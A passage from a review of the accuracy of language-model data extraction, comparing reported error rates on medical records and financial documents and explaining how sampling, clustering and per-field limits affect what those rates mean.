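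The value of 0.1 is an assumption, and a team should estimate the correlation from its own results. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes clustered standard errors, which account for the correlation directly. The correlation has a large effect when a sample has many fields and few documents. Nachbar and colleagues' test set had 395 documented values from only ten patients. At a correlation of 0.1, these carry about as much information as 80 independent values. The model's measured accuracy was 83.8%, but its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 90%. Where errors recur across one supplier's invoices, a team should treat each supplier, rather than each invoice, as a cluster.

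### Separate limits for critical fields

Like the character error rate, other measures of text similarity can hide wrong values. He et al. scored systems by the overlap between each system's words and the correct text, and by the share of financial facts each system preserved. Qwen3.5 had slightly more overlap than Llama 4 Maverick (98.1% against 98.0%) but preserved fewer of the facts (89.7% against 96.9%).

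Averaging over facts or fields helps, but can still hide a serious weakness. The OCR system MinerU2.5 preserved 94.6% of facts overall but only 54% of currency symbols and units. Averaging across documents can hide one too. In Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.5 Flash had an overall F1 of 79.8%, but its F1 was 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages and 27.9% on those of more than 50.

Lonkar's framework for financial documents, published in November 2026, deals with this by having an organisation decide which fields are critical and set a maximum error rate for each type, such as amounts, identifiers, signs, currencies and reporting periods. A system passes only if it meets every one of these limits and its overall score is high enough.

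The test uses the upper confidence bound on each error rate, which is the highest rate plausible given the sample. The table shows a hypothetical example with 1,000 independent invoices of 20 fields each and a 1% limit on wrong totals.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fields overall | 40 of 20,000 (0.2%) | 60 of 20,000 (0.3%) |
| Wrong invoice totals | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 3 of 1,000 (0.3%) |
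| Upper 95% bound for totals | 5.2% | 0.8% |
| Meets the 1% limit | No | Yes |

System A has the better average, but all its errors are in the invoice total. Lonkar proves that any weighted average can produce this kind of reversal. Giving the totals more weight makes such a reversal less likely but can't rule it out.

Strict limits need large samples. If a sample contains no errors, the number of independent critical fields needed to show that the error rate is at most *η* is:

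*n* ≥ log(*α*) / log(1 − *η*)

Here *α* is the accepted risk of a wrong conclusion. For a limit of 0.1% and a risk of 5%, this gives 2,995 fields. A bank that tests five limits can keep the combined risk at 5% by allowing 1% for each. This raises the number to 4,603 fields per limit, and clustering raises it further.

Even a sample of 2,995 fields is a bare minimum, because a single error in it means failure. A system with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing. A bank that doesn't want to reject good systems needs a larger sample, which can show that the rate is below the limit even if it contains a few errors.

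The framework is theoretical. Lonkar reports no performance results for any system and no evidence that separate limits reduce serious mistakes in practice. Each organisation must also choose its own limits, which is probably the hardest part. The case for the framework rests on sound arithmetic, since an average alone can't show that the amounts are right. A system that fails a limit may still be useful if a person checks the critical fields before anyone relies on them.

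## Error rates reported for medical records

Language models are as accurate as trained people on some medical extraction tasks and far less accurate on others. In 2026, a team at Stanford found that seven models were about as accurate as lung specialists at answering questions from clinic notes. Another team found that models were much less accurate than professional abstractors, who read patients' files and enter the data that heart registries collect. On similar questions, the models in the two studies did about equally well. The findings differ mostly because the teams' other questions were different and they scored the people differently.

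### Heart registries

A clinical registry collects the same details about every patient who has a particular treatment, so that hospitals can compare their results. The American College of Cardiology's registries define hundreds of questions, which abstractors answer from the patient's file. In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to answer the complex questions and the older Claude Haiku 3.5 to answer the simple ones.

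The main test used 232 questions about procedures to examine or open the heart's arteries and covered 25 patients. Some questions didn't apply to every patient, so the test produced 4,214 answers. Each prompt contained the registry's own definition of the question, any list of permitted answers, and an instruction to decline if unsure. Two certified abstractors had already answered every question independently and settled their differences by discussion.

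The models matched the agreed answer exactly in 87% of cases and partly in 2%, were wrong in 9%, and declined to answer in 1%. The two abstractors agreed with each other about 98% of the time before discussion, but this isn't directly comparable because it measures one person against another. If each discussion settled on one of the two original answers, an abstractor matched the final answer about 99% of the time on average. On that assumption, the models made roughly nine times as many errors as one abstractor.

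Before the test, the abstractors sorted the questions by how much reasoning each one needs. The table covers the 157 questions with at least 20 answers.

| Type of question | Number of questions | Average accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a drug was given or an event occurred | 62 | 96.1% | 78–100% |
| Whether the patient has a condition | 41 | 94.9% | 68–100% |
| Administrative details | 18 | 93.7% | 48–100% |
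| Laboratory and physical measurements | 10 | 90.1% | 72–100% |
| Clinical interpretation | 22 | 76.6% | 12–100% |
| Timing of events | 4 | 62.0% | 20–88% |

The stronger model answered the harder questions, so the choice of model doesn't explain the decline. Accuracy also varied widely within a category. All the answers about diabetes and high blood pressure were correct, but only 68% of the answers about past heart attacks were. Files often mix heart attacks a doctor confirmed with ones the patient only reported.

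Average accuracy on the timing questions was 62%, but it would be 76%, about the same as for clinical interpretation, without the question about time of arrival at hospital. Accuracy on that question was 20%, compared with 60%, 80% and 88% on the other three. Arrival time is difficult because the ambulance crew, the triage nurse and the ward may each record a different one. The scoring rules also don't mention any tolerance for times, so an answer a few minutes off apparently counted as wrong.

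Timing questions also came with much more text. For most questions, the model received only the types of document that the abstractors had chosen as relevant, but for arrival, discharge and the start of the procedure, it received the whole file. In an earlier trial on three patients at another hospital, the model found an average of 89 sources that might contain the answer to each question about a patient's medical history, and it could answer from only 42% of them. The low timing scores may therefore partly reflect long input. The overall 87% also depends on the abstractors' selection of documents, and a system without that help might do worse.

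The models rarely declined to answer, even on questions they usually got wrong. The hardest question asked why the patient had come for the procedure, which requires weighing symptoms, heart tracings and blood tests and then choosing from a list of codes. The model answered it for all 25 patients and was right about three. On a question about planned bypass surgery, it declined for 6 of 24 patients and got one of its 18 answers wrong. Declining can work on this kind of file, but it happened too rarely to keep wrong answers out of the registry.

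Matheson and colleagues carried out the study for Carta Healthcare, the company whose abstractors produced the reference answers. Each question covered at most 25 patients, so the figures for single questions are rough, but the gap between simple and interpretive questions is too large and consistent to be due to chance.

### Lung clinic notes

*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (Chen, Maddali and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on notes from Stanford's clinic for interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that inflame or scar the lungs. The models answered ten yes/no questions about diagnosis, treatment and progression using the latest note for each of 100 patients. The notes had a median length of 1,788 words.

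Short, direct questions worked badly, so the team added explicit rules. For example, a patient taking the drug nintedanib counted as having the disease. If two parts of a note conflicted, the model had to follow the section headed "assessment and plan". A physician revised the rules until GPT-4o answered every question correctly on ten separate notes. Three lung specialists then independently answered the same questions on the 100 test notes and agreed on the reference answers.

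The table shows six of the models, with precision and recall for the "yes" answers.

| Model | Temperature | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 1 | 97.5% | 95.5% | 97.0% |
| o1 | 1 | 97.3% | 96.9% | 94.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 95.5% | 95.7% | 90.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 92.0% | 95.9% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 0 | 90.6% | 89.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 70.2% | 53.5% | 93.8% |

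The physicians averaged 96.2%, and seven of the 12 models did not differ significantly from them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 95.5%. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse, mainly because it missed a fifth of the true "yes" cases. The team had refined its prompts with GPT-4o and used them unchanged for every model, so the ranking probably favours OpenAI's models.

The published 95% interval for the best model, 97.3% to 97.7%, is too narrow to describe its accuracy on new patients. It seems to reflect only the variation between runs. Treating the 1,000 answers as independent would give an interval of about 96.3% to 98.3%, and accounting for their grouping, with ten answers from each note, would widen it further.

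Each model answered every question ten times. Agreement is the share of those runs that gave the most common answer. It was close to 100% at temperature zero, and between 93% and 100% for the reasoning models, which ran at a temperature of 1. This measure gives higher figures than comparing two runs directly. At 93% agreement, two randomly chosen runs would disagree on between 8% of answers, if the variation was concentrated in a few questions, and 14%, if it was spread over many.

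Chen and colleagues suggest that one request per note is enough at temperature zero. One request may be enough to get a stable answer, but that answer can still be wrong. GPT-3.5 Turbo was almost perfectly repeatable, and about 30% of its answers were wrong. The most accurate models in the study were reasoning models, which were less repeatable. The near-perfect agreement was also measured on yes/no answers, which have little room to vary, so it may not carry over to dates or free text.

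### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

On the simple questions of whether a patient had a condition or had received a drug, the heart registry models were right 95% to 96% of the time, close to the better scores at Stanford. Questions about times, reasons and clinical judgements lowered their average.

The lung study shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Nearly every model could tell whether a patient had sarcoidosis, a disease that doctors usually confirm with a biopsy. Models were generally 80% to 90% accurate at judging whether breathing symptoms had got worse. Some notes recorded an increased cough in the history but described the patient as stable in the plan, often because the doctor had copied text from an earlier visit. When gpt-oss-120b had to choose the type of lung disease from seven categories, its accuracy fell from 97.5% to 91.1%.

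The amount of text differed too. A clinic note of under 2,000 words has one author and usually one conclusion, and the Stanford prompts contained a rule for choosing between conflicting sections. A hospital file may contain dozens of notes by different people, with no simple rule for deciding which one is right.

The human benchmarks were also very different. At Stanford, the three physicians were scored against a consensus they had written themselves, so their score of 96.2% is too high. It is still lower than the roughly 99% that the heart registry abstractors achieved under similarly lenient scoring. Abstractors extract data for a living and know the registry's definitions. Chen and colleagues attribute the physicians' errors to overlooking details and not following the prompt's rules. A model can therefore be as accurate as a busy specialist but much less accurate than a trained abstractor.

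### Ambiguous reports and long files

Vague wording can make even a short document hard to extract data from. In *Phenotyping prostate cancer in a national health system using large language models*, Dykstra and Tsao (2026) report that models extracted the location and size of suspicious areas from individual MRI reports with 100% accuracy, and a standard score for cancer risk with 98%. But when the models recorded from these reports that cancer had spread to the lymph nodes or bones, they were right only 84% to 86% of the time.

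For reports of PSMA PET/CT scans, which highlight prostate cancer cells, precision was 98% for spread to the bones and 100% for spread to the lymph nodes. Most errors came from ambiguous reports. A radiologist may write that a spot on a bone could be cancer or an old injury, and a yes/no field can't record that doubt. Adding "uncertain" as a third answer would probably prevent more of these errors than using a better model.

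Accuracy can be high even when files are long. *VISTA Architect* (2026) describes a system that prepares patients' histories for tumour boards, the meetings at which specialists decide on cancer treatment. GPT-4.1 extracted events from each part of a file, and GPT-5 combined them. The test covered 15 details for each of 1,180 patients with chest cancers. Dates of birth and sex were correct for every patient, and radiotherapy was correct for 99.1%.

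Allergies were correct for 94.8% of patients, which leaves about 61 with a wrong entry in a critical field. These figures also depend on GPT-5, which judged each value against the original record. Because GPT-5 had also helped produce the values, it may have repeated some of its own misreadings. Clinicians checked its judgments for 30 patients.

### Flatiron's cancer data

Flatiron Health is an American company that sells data from cancer patients' records to customers such as drug developers. *Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data* (Estevez, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's three-part method for testing extracted data, called VALID (Validation of Accuracy for LLM/ML-Extracted Information and Data).

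The first part compares the model with expert abstractors, one variable at a time. Flatiron Health's *A framework for evaluating performance of LLM-based extraction* (2025) explains that, in Britain and Germany, two people independently extract data from the same records. In its work on cancer progression, Flatiron Health scored both the model and a human abstractor against a second abstractor's records. This is fairer than the Stanford comparison because the person being scored did not help create the reference.

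Independent mistakes in the second abstractor's records lower both scores by about the same amount, so equal scores still suggest equal error rates.

The second part consists of automatic checks for impossible or inconsistent values, such as a treatment that starts after the patient's death. Such errors can occur even when accuracy on individual fields is high. Flatiron Health's *Can You Trust Real-World Data Extracted by a Large Language Model (LLM)?* points out that a date only a few days off can put events in the wrong order.

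The third part tests whether analyzing the extracted data gives the same result as using human-extracted data or an outside source. The method also compares accuracy between demographic groups.

Flatiron Health's best-known test concerned cancer progression, the point at which a tumour grows or spreads. A patient's file contains many dates, and earlier software often picked the wrong one, according to Clinical Research News' *LLMs Transform Clinical Trial Data Analysis with Human-Level Accuracy* (2025). Across 14 types of cancer, Flatiron reported F1 scores similar to those of human abstractors, and almost identical estimates of how long patients lived without progression. This task also depends on dates, so the poor results on heart registries evidently don't apply to every date. Flatiron had optimised its model for this task, while the heart registry team used general instructions for all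 its questions.

*Extending the Validation of Accuracy for Large Language Model* (2026) applied VALID to prostate cancer records in Britain and compared the results with the national cancer registry.

| Measure | Extracted data | National registry |
|---|---|---|
| One-year survival, stage III | 98.9% | 97.7% |
| One-year survival, stage IV | 85.4% | 84.3% |
| Cancer already spread at diagnosis (2021) | 18.6% | 16.4% |
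| Prostate removed by surgery (2021) | 15.6% | 14.6% |

The small differences needn't be errors, because the two sources may cover different patients. Close agreement also doesn't show that individual records are right. If a model wrongly recorded spread in 40 of 1,000 patients and missed it in another 40, the overall percentage would be right, but 80 patients would have a false record. Replication is therefore much better evidence that the records can be used in a survival study than that a hospital can rely on them for one patient's stage.

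These results come from a company with a commercial interest in them. The design of the comparison is sound, but an outside team's test on the same records would be more convincing.

### Radiotherapy notes and routine data

Staff at an ordinary hospital enter data less accurately than two careful abstractors. Nachbar and colleagues had an expert check a prostate cancer database, and the expert corrected about 7.5% of the hospital staff's entries. They used the corrected values to test Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on German notes from ten patients. The model wrote each answer five times, and software kept the most common version.

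| Outcome | Share of scored fields |
|---|---|
| Both gave the same value | 79.0% |
| Both recorded the value as unknown | 4.8% |
| The model gave a different value | 8.6% |
| The model gave a value where the database had none | 5.5% |
| The model missed a value | 2.0% |

The model's 8.6% can't be compared directly with the staff's 7.5%, because the staff's figure also includes values they had left out. Counting all of the model's errors gives about 16%, roughly twice the staff's rate. This comparison is rough because it covers only ten patients, and because the expert saw the existing entries and so may have missed some mistakes in them.

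The hallucination rate depends even more on the denominator. The model added a value in about 22 fields, which is 5.5% of all scored fields but more than half of the about 41 fields that had no value in the database. Most of these errors confused the cancer's stage judged from an examination with the stage judged from tissue removed in surgery.

The model also did poorly on dates, finding the right diagnosis date for five of the ten patients. One wrong answer gave the month as 19, which a simple format check would have rejected. Another was 1 January 1901, the prompt's code for a missing date, which a program that didn't know the code could have treated as real. A larger version of the model, with 70 billion parameters, did no better overall, matching 80% of fields compared with 83.8% for the small one.

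### Summaries of consultations and hospital files

Error rates for medical summaries don't transfer directly to extraction. A summary has no fixed list of fields, and its writer has to decide what to leave out, so whether an omission counts as an error is partly a matter of opinion. Hallucinations in summaries also range from an invented drug to a slightly wrong reason for a visit.

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of mock consultations with general practitioners. They tried 18 set-ups on 25 transcripts each. Two doctors reviewed every note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained something the transcript did not support. Of 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, 1,712 (3.45%) contained relevant information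 missing from the note.

There were nine omissions for every hallucination. The two percentages differ only by a factor of about two because they have different denominators. A hallucination was more likely to be serious, since 44% of them could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 17% of omissions. But there were still more serious omissions (286) than serious hallucinations (84).

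The 1.47% is an average over good and bad set-ups. One set-up extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. It produced 25 serious hallucinations across the 25 notes, compared with 4 for a structured prompt that wrote the note directly. Another set-up returned the note as JSON, and after several revisions of the prompt it had two serious hallucinations and no serious omissions. The team was working on prompts for its own product, and mock consultations are probably tidier than real ones.

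Kornblith (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reports that 42% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 real emergency visits in San Francisco contained a hallucination. Much of the apparent gap between this rate and 1.47% comes from counting summaries rather than sentences. The notes in the mock consultations averaged 29 sentences. If 1.47% of sentences contain a hallucination and the errors are independent, about 35% of notes that long will contain at least one. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, notes that published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%.

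Most of the errors in the emergency summaries were minor. Their average score for potential harm was 0.57 out of 7, and only three errors had the potential for permanent harm or worse. Forty-seven percent of the summaries left out something clinically relevant.

A tool that hospitals already use had a higher error rate per statement. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises an August 2026 preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues about a tool from Epic, which makes hospital record software. The team divided 671 summaries from a group of seven hospitals into 40,452 statements. An automated detector marked 11.79% of the statements as hallucinations, or about seven per summary.

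The detector's accuracy is uncertain. It agreed with physicians on 97% of statements in a check of five summaries. If it is wrong about 3% of statements in general, the true hallucination rate could be from about 9% to 15%, but five summaries are too few to establish that error rate. The tool also used an average of only 5.8% of the available notes. Hospital notes repeat one another, so it may have missed less than 94% of the information, but it could easily miss a fact that appears only once.

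When the team generated summaries again, only 37.9% of 385 pairs had the same meaning. This result, too, would look better as a rate per statement. A summary contains about 60 statements, and if changing any one of them counts as a difference, 98.4% repeatability per statement would be enough to produce that result. Nearly all the doctors surveyed found the tool easy to use, but only 45.9% were comfortable relying on it with little checking.

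### What each rate counts

The table lists the main error rates and the age of the models tested. None of the named models is among the leading ones of December 2026, so the same tests would probably give better results today. The improvement may be smaller where the documents are ambiguous or contradictory.

| Material | What the rate counts | Rate | Model and year of release |
|---|---|---|---|
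| Heart registries | Answers that exactly matched two abstractors' agreed answer | 87% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026), Claude Haiku 3.5 (2024) |
| Lung clinic notes | Yes/no answers that matched three physicians' consensus, best model | 97.5% | gpt-oss-120b (2025) |
| Chest cancer files | Patients whose allergies GPT-5 judged correct | 94.8% | GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 (2025) |
| Radiotherapy notes | Scored fields that matched a corrected database, including unknown values | 83.8% | Llama 3.1 8B (2024) |
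| Mock consultations | Sentences in the note with unsupported content | 1.47% | GPT-4 (2023) |
| Mock consultations | Sentences in the transcript with relevant content missing from the note | 3.45% | GPT-4 (2023) |
| Emergency visits | Summaries with at least one hallucination | 42% | GPT-4 (2023) |
| Hospital files | Statements that an automated detector marked as hallucinations | 11.79% | Epic's tool, as used before September 2026 |

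## Error rates reported for financial documents

The best models of 2025 extracted about 96% of fields correctly from clean invoices. They did worse on scans, and on company reports with hundreds of fields they sometimes returned no usable record. Models reading financial documents are also prone to errors in which every digit matches the page, but the amount is a thousand times too small, is missing its minus sign or belongs to another year.

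### Invoices, receipts and cheques

*Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing* (Berghaus, Berger and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on three public collections of page images. It counted a field as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, apart from spacing and date format. The table shows the percentage of fields that four of the models got right when they read the image directly.

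| Model | 500 synthetic invoices | 350 scanned invoices | 1,000 scanned receipts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5 | 92.7 | 87.5 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 96.0 | 88.0 | 69.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 96.3 | 86.9 | 53.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7 | 82.1 | 66.9 |

The scanned invoices come from an archive of tobacco industry papers and have stamps, handwritten notes and uneven print. Each has up to seven fields to extract, including the invoice number, due date and tax. If errors were independent, a system with 92.7% field accuracy would get every field right on about 59% of invoices with seven fields.

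The receipts have four fields, including the shop's full address. A single wrong character in the address makes the whole field count as wrong, which probably explains part of the low scores. Accuracy on the totals may well be higher than the average across fields.

On the synthetic invoices, models scored far lower on the IBAN (international bank account number) than on any other field. They confused zero with the letters O and U, and context gives little help because the string is arbitrary. All three collections are public, so the models may have seen some of these pages in training, which would inflate the scores.

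Newer models do better on everyday business documents. In the July 2026 test by Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash reached an F1 of 98.2% on supply-chain and other transaction documents, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, reached 99.0%. However, in building the reference records for real documents, the team accepted any value that several extraction systems agreed on, so errors shared by those systems count as correct.

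One easy field can also inflate an average. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on bank cheques, with fields for the payee, amount, date and bank. Every system named the bank almost perfectly, but the cheques came from only three banks, which made that field easy.

### Bank statements and loan files

In *AI-BAAM*, Ng, Chu and colleagues (2025) describe a system that reads bank statements for lenders to small businesses in Malaysia. They compared 15 combinations of OCR engine and GPT model on statements from six banks. The best combination scored 100% on the bank's name, account holder, account number and statement date, and 94.8% on the address. The team's own software, which finds values by matching each page to a template, scored 100% on all five fields.

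Templates suit this task because the six banks use only a few layouts between them. Someone has to write a new template when a bank redesigns its statement, whereas a language model may be able to read the new layout without changes. The comparison also favours the templates because the team built them for these banks.

The template software scored about 98% on the transaction tables, which list dates, descriptions, debits, credits and balances. That score measures character-by-character similarity, so it doesn't show how many amounts were exactly right.

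The best evidence for loan agreements is still a small test of credit agreements by Ferguson and colleagues. Their published average of 56.3% understates how well models read these contracts, because it includes zeros for the two Anthropic models, whose service rejected every agreement. The other four models averaged 84.4%, so a lender would still have to correct about two of the 13 fields per agreement, on average.

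### Annual reports and regulatory filings

In the same study, six leading models from 2025 made 42 attempts to fill the 369-field schema for company reports, and none of the attempts produced a valid record.

Most of these failures had little to do with reading figures. In 19 attempts the model returned nothing, and in 20 it put a comma before a closing bracket, an error that strict JSON software rejects but ordinary software could repair. The zero result shows that these models could not reliably write a record of about 24,000 tokens in one pass, but it does not show how many of the values would have been right.

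It also distorts the study's overall result. The seven reports supply 84% of the scored fields, and including them lowers the overall pass rate from 28% to 4.6%.

In the sports results domain, 90% of outputs were valid but only 12.5% of fields passed. That pass rate also needs careful interpretation, because a single field can be a whole nested list of athletes, and a mistake in the list's structure can fail the field even when most of the names and times are right.

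By mid-2026, coding agents could handle long financial documents much better. On the finance and fund-holding documents in Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues' test, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, reached an F1 of 96.2%, compared with 75.4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash writing its answer in one pass. The difference was largest on tables of more than a thousand rows, drawn from all business areas, where Gemini scored 1.5% and Claude Code 87.8%. An agent can avoid stopping early by writing a program that works through the pages in turn. The scores are not directly comparable with Ferguson and colleagues' because the documents differ, but the best systems no longer fail completely, as systems did in 2025.

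*FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested how correctly models read tables, which is a separate skill from writing a long record. The team used the annual reports of 453 large American companies, with an average of 19 tables per report. They removed a number from a sentence in the management's commentary and asked the model to restore it from the tables. Some numbers were in a single cell, while others required a calculation, such as a percentage change. The team counted any answer that contradicted the tables as a hallucination.

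Claude Sonnet 4 restored 95.6% of 2,406 numbers, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91.9%, GPT-4.1 89.2% and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B 37.0%. The models received the tables as text, so the test excludes errors in reading images. It also excludes ambiguous cases, because the team kept a number only if the three leading models all judged that the report contained enough information to restore it. Gemini scored higher than Claude on a smaller set of 300 numbers that financial experts had checked, so the results don't establish which of the two is more accurate.

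Small models that a bank can run on its own hardware are less accurate. In *Show Your Work*, Nandula (2026) gave ten open models 1,000 questions about 90 recent filings by 45 American companies. The correct answers came from the machine-readable tags that companies attach to figures in their filings. For each question, the model received three pages and had to return the value, its scale, the page number and an exact quotation containing the figure.

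The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, answered 82.7% of the answerable questions correctly with a valid quotation. Average accuracy across all ten models was 79.2% for current-period figures in the main financial statements. It fell to 46.0% for business-segment figures and 41.4% for numbers in running text, a weakness that a test made up mainly of balance sheets would not reveal.

### Financial facts in page images

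*FinCriticalED* (He et al.) tests an earlier step, converting a page image into text. Annotators marked 9,481 facts on its 859 pages: numbers, dates, currencies and units, names, and financial terms such as "net income". About three-quarters of the pages come from legal documents such as credit and merger agreements, and only 44 come from formal financial statements, so the results are more informative about contracts than about balance sheets.

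The 13 systems preserved between 65.7% and 97.2% of the facts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest. GPT-5 scored 81.7% overall but only 66.8% on numbers. Much of the shortfall on numbers was omission. GPT-5 left out 24% of them, often because its output broke off partway down the page.

It is not entirely clear whether the paper's scores count omissions as errors. The paper's formula divides the number of correct facts by the number of annotated facts, but its published instructions for the GPT-4o judge divide by only the number of facts found in the output. If the scores follow the instructions, they are too high for systems that skip text.

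Financial experts also reviewed 306 outputs from six of the systems. The table shows how many pages had at least one critical fact wrong.

| System | Pages with a critical error |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.7% |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 17.6% |
| MinerU2.5 | 23.5% |
| GPT-4o | 52.9% |
| GPT-5 | 58.0% |
| Gemma 3n | 74.5% |

Llama 4 Maverick preserved 96.9% of facts in the main test, where the average page has 11 facts. If errors were independent, about 29% of pages with 11 facts would have at least one wrong. The experts' review found a lower figure, which suggests that errors cluster on difficult pages, although the experts saw only about 50 pages per system. Pages that mixed tables with text had the most critical errors.

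### Documents built to be difficult

*ExtractBench Pro*, by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, tests systems on the hardest documents they might be given. The team had coding agents search real documents for features that make extraction difficult, then write programs that generate artificial documents with the same features. Each program starts from made-up data, so the correct value of every field is known without annotation. The 100 documents contain 2,622 pages and 144,141 values in total, and come from seven areas including finance, law and healthcare.

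The difficulties include private terminology, totals that count only certain rows, diagrams, and rules on one page that change the meaning of figures on another. The team ran several extraction systems on each draft and made easy drafts harder, aiming for documents that few or none of the systems got entirely right.

| System | Documents entirely right | Average F1 | Cost per page |
|---|---|---|---|
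| Claude Code, Opus 5.5 | 61% | 93.1% | 41.2 cents |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 96.3% | 95.2 cents |
| LlamaExtract, most expensive tier | 56% | 92.7% | 36.6 cents |
| Datalab Accurate | 42% | 82.5% | 7.3 cents |
| LlamaExtract Agentic | 38% | 80.6% | 3.1 cents |

Because of this selection, the 61% result is a poor guide to performance on ordinary invoices. A plain invoice has perhaps 20 fields and no amendments or private definitions, while these documents average more than 1,400 values each. The scores of 98% to 99% on transaction documents are a better guide for everyday paperwork.

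The test is more relevant to a bank that handles fund reports or amended filings. On the 22 documents with special rules of interpretation, Claude Code averaged an F1 of 97.5% but got only eight entirely right. On 84 of the 100 documents, at least one of the top three systems was perfect, but a user without the correct answers would not know which one to trust.

The authors work for the company that makes LlamaExtract, which accounts for four of the 18 configurations tested. LlamaExtract did not come first, which makes the top of the ranking more believable. But the authors chose the documents and their difficulty, and they emphasise cost per page, where LlamaExtract does well. A repeat by an independent team would be useful.

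The gap between 61% and 59% is too small to show which of the two leading systems is more accurate, because each system processed each document only once. The systems had up to three hours per document. With a 30-minute limit, Claude Code would have got 51% right.

### Scale, sign, period, direction and footnotes

Most character-reading errors in financial documents are the same ones that occur in other documents. Five other types of error come from how accountants present figures. The examples in the table are invented.

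| Error | On the page | In the record |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands read as units | Revenue of 4,215 in a table headed "in thousands" | Revenue of 4,215 |
| Lost minus sign | Net income of (318) | A profit of 318 |
| Wrong year's column | Cash of 96 in 2025 and 112 in 2024 | Cash of 112 in 2025 |
| Debit for credit | 2,400 in the "paid out" column | 2,400 received |
| Missed footnote | Debt of 850, with a note that this excludes leases of 120 | Debt including leases of 850 |

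Scale errors appear to be the most common of these, at least in small models. The ten models in Nandula's study gave 944 wrong values with genuine quotations that contained the reported digits. Of these values, 57% had the wrong scale or unit, 30% came from another period or column of the right line, and 13% were for a different item. Scale errors affected about 5% of all answers. A few questions were unfair because the page did not state the unit, but excluding them lowers the share of scale errors among the wrong values only from 57% to 54%.

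*FAITH* reports that Llama 3.3 70B often returned figures such as "$150" for "$150 million". Correcting these scale errors alone would have raised the model's accuracy from 37.0% to 57.7%.

Using a figure from the wrong period can cause an error just as large. When asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives over the first nine months of 2025, Qwen3.5-9B quoted the correct line but took its figure from another column. It answered minus 2,874 million dollars instead of 3,145 million, an error of about 6 billion dollars. *Fin-RATE* (2026), another test on company filings, also treats wrong units and wrong periods as separate kinds of error.

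Lost minus signs are harder to count. Nandula did not score signs, because companies display negative values inconsistently. He et al. count a number as wrong if its brackets disappear, but include these errors in their rate for all numbers. A company that cares about losses and refunds has to measure sign errors itself, and Lonkar's framework would set a separate limit for those errors.

People make these mistakes too. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026) lists a $1.3 billion dividend misstatement at the Fidelity Magellan fund in 1995, caused by an omitted minus sign, and an $11 million overstatement of Kodak's severance costs in 2005, caused by extra zeros.

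Swapping debit and credit throws off a cash-flow total by twice the transaction amount. If a model records a payment of 2,400 as a receipt, the account appears 4,800 better off than it is. A few such swaps could make a shrinking balance appear to grow, misleading a lender who judges a small business by its bank statements.

Footnotes cause trouble because the figure beside the label looks right until the reader reaches the note. In the amended investment filing from *ExtractBench Pro*, page 5 lists a holding at 181,170, while the table on page 32 gives 164,865. Only the note on page 2 shows that the page 32 figure is the valid one. A model that stops at page 5 returns an invalid figure that is in the filing and belongs to the right company, so a quotation from that page would appear to confirm it.

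### Live use in banks and audit firms

The studies above all measure accuracy on fixed sets of documents. The page-selection study at the bank OCBC comes closest to daily work, since it used files from the bank's own customer checks. Ng and colleagues used data from 611 real loan applicants to test whether bank statements help predict default. Neither study gives an error rate recorded while bank staff were relying on the extracted values, and none of the others covers work inside an audit firm. The US Department of Veterans Affairs used its contract-review tool in practice, but ProPublica's investigation produced examples of wrong amounts and no overall error rate.

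This is little evidence compared with the 144,141 scored values in *ExtractBench Pro* alone. Error rates in live use could be higher than benchmark rates because new suppliers and layouts keep arriving. Errors that cause losses could be rarer than benchmark rates suggest, because a clerk who compares an invoice with the purchase order will catch some mistakes.

### What each financial rate counts

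The table gives the best result in each study, with two exceptions. Every model failed on the 369-field reports, and the experts' page review did not include the most accurate system.

| Study | What the rate counts | Rate | Model and year of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berghaus and colleagues | Fields on scanned invoices that exactly matched the reference | 92.7% | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) |
| Ferguson and colleagues | Fields right in long credit agreements | 86.9% | GPT-5 (2025) |
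| Ferguson and colleagues | Valid records from company reports with a 369-field schema | 0% | All six models (2025) |
| Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues | Average F1 on finance documents | 96.3% | LlamaExtract Agentic Plus (2026) |
| Zhang, Fu and colleagues | Hidden numbers restored from the tables of annual reports | 95.6% | Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) |
| Nandula | Answerable questions about filings answered correctly with an exact quotation, in one attempt | 82.7% | Qwen3.5-9B (2026) |
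| He and colleagues | Marked facts preserved when a page image becomes text | 97.2% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) |
| He and colleagues | Pages with at least one critical fact wrong | 15.7% | Llama 4 Maverick (2025) |
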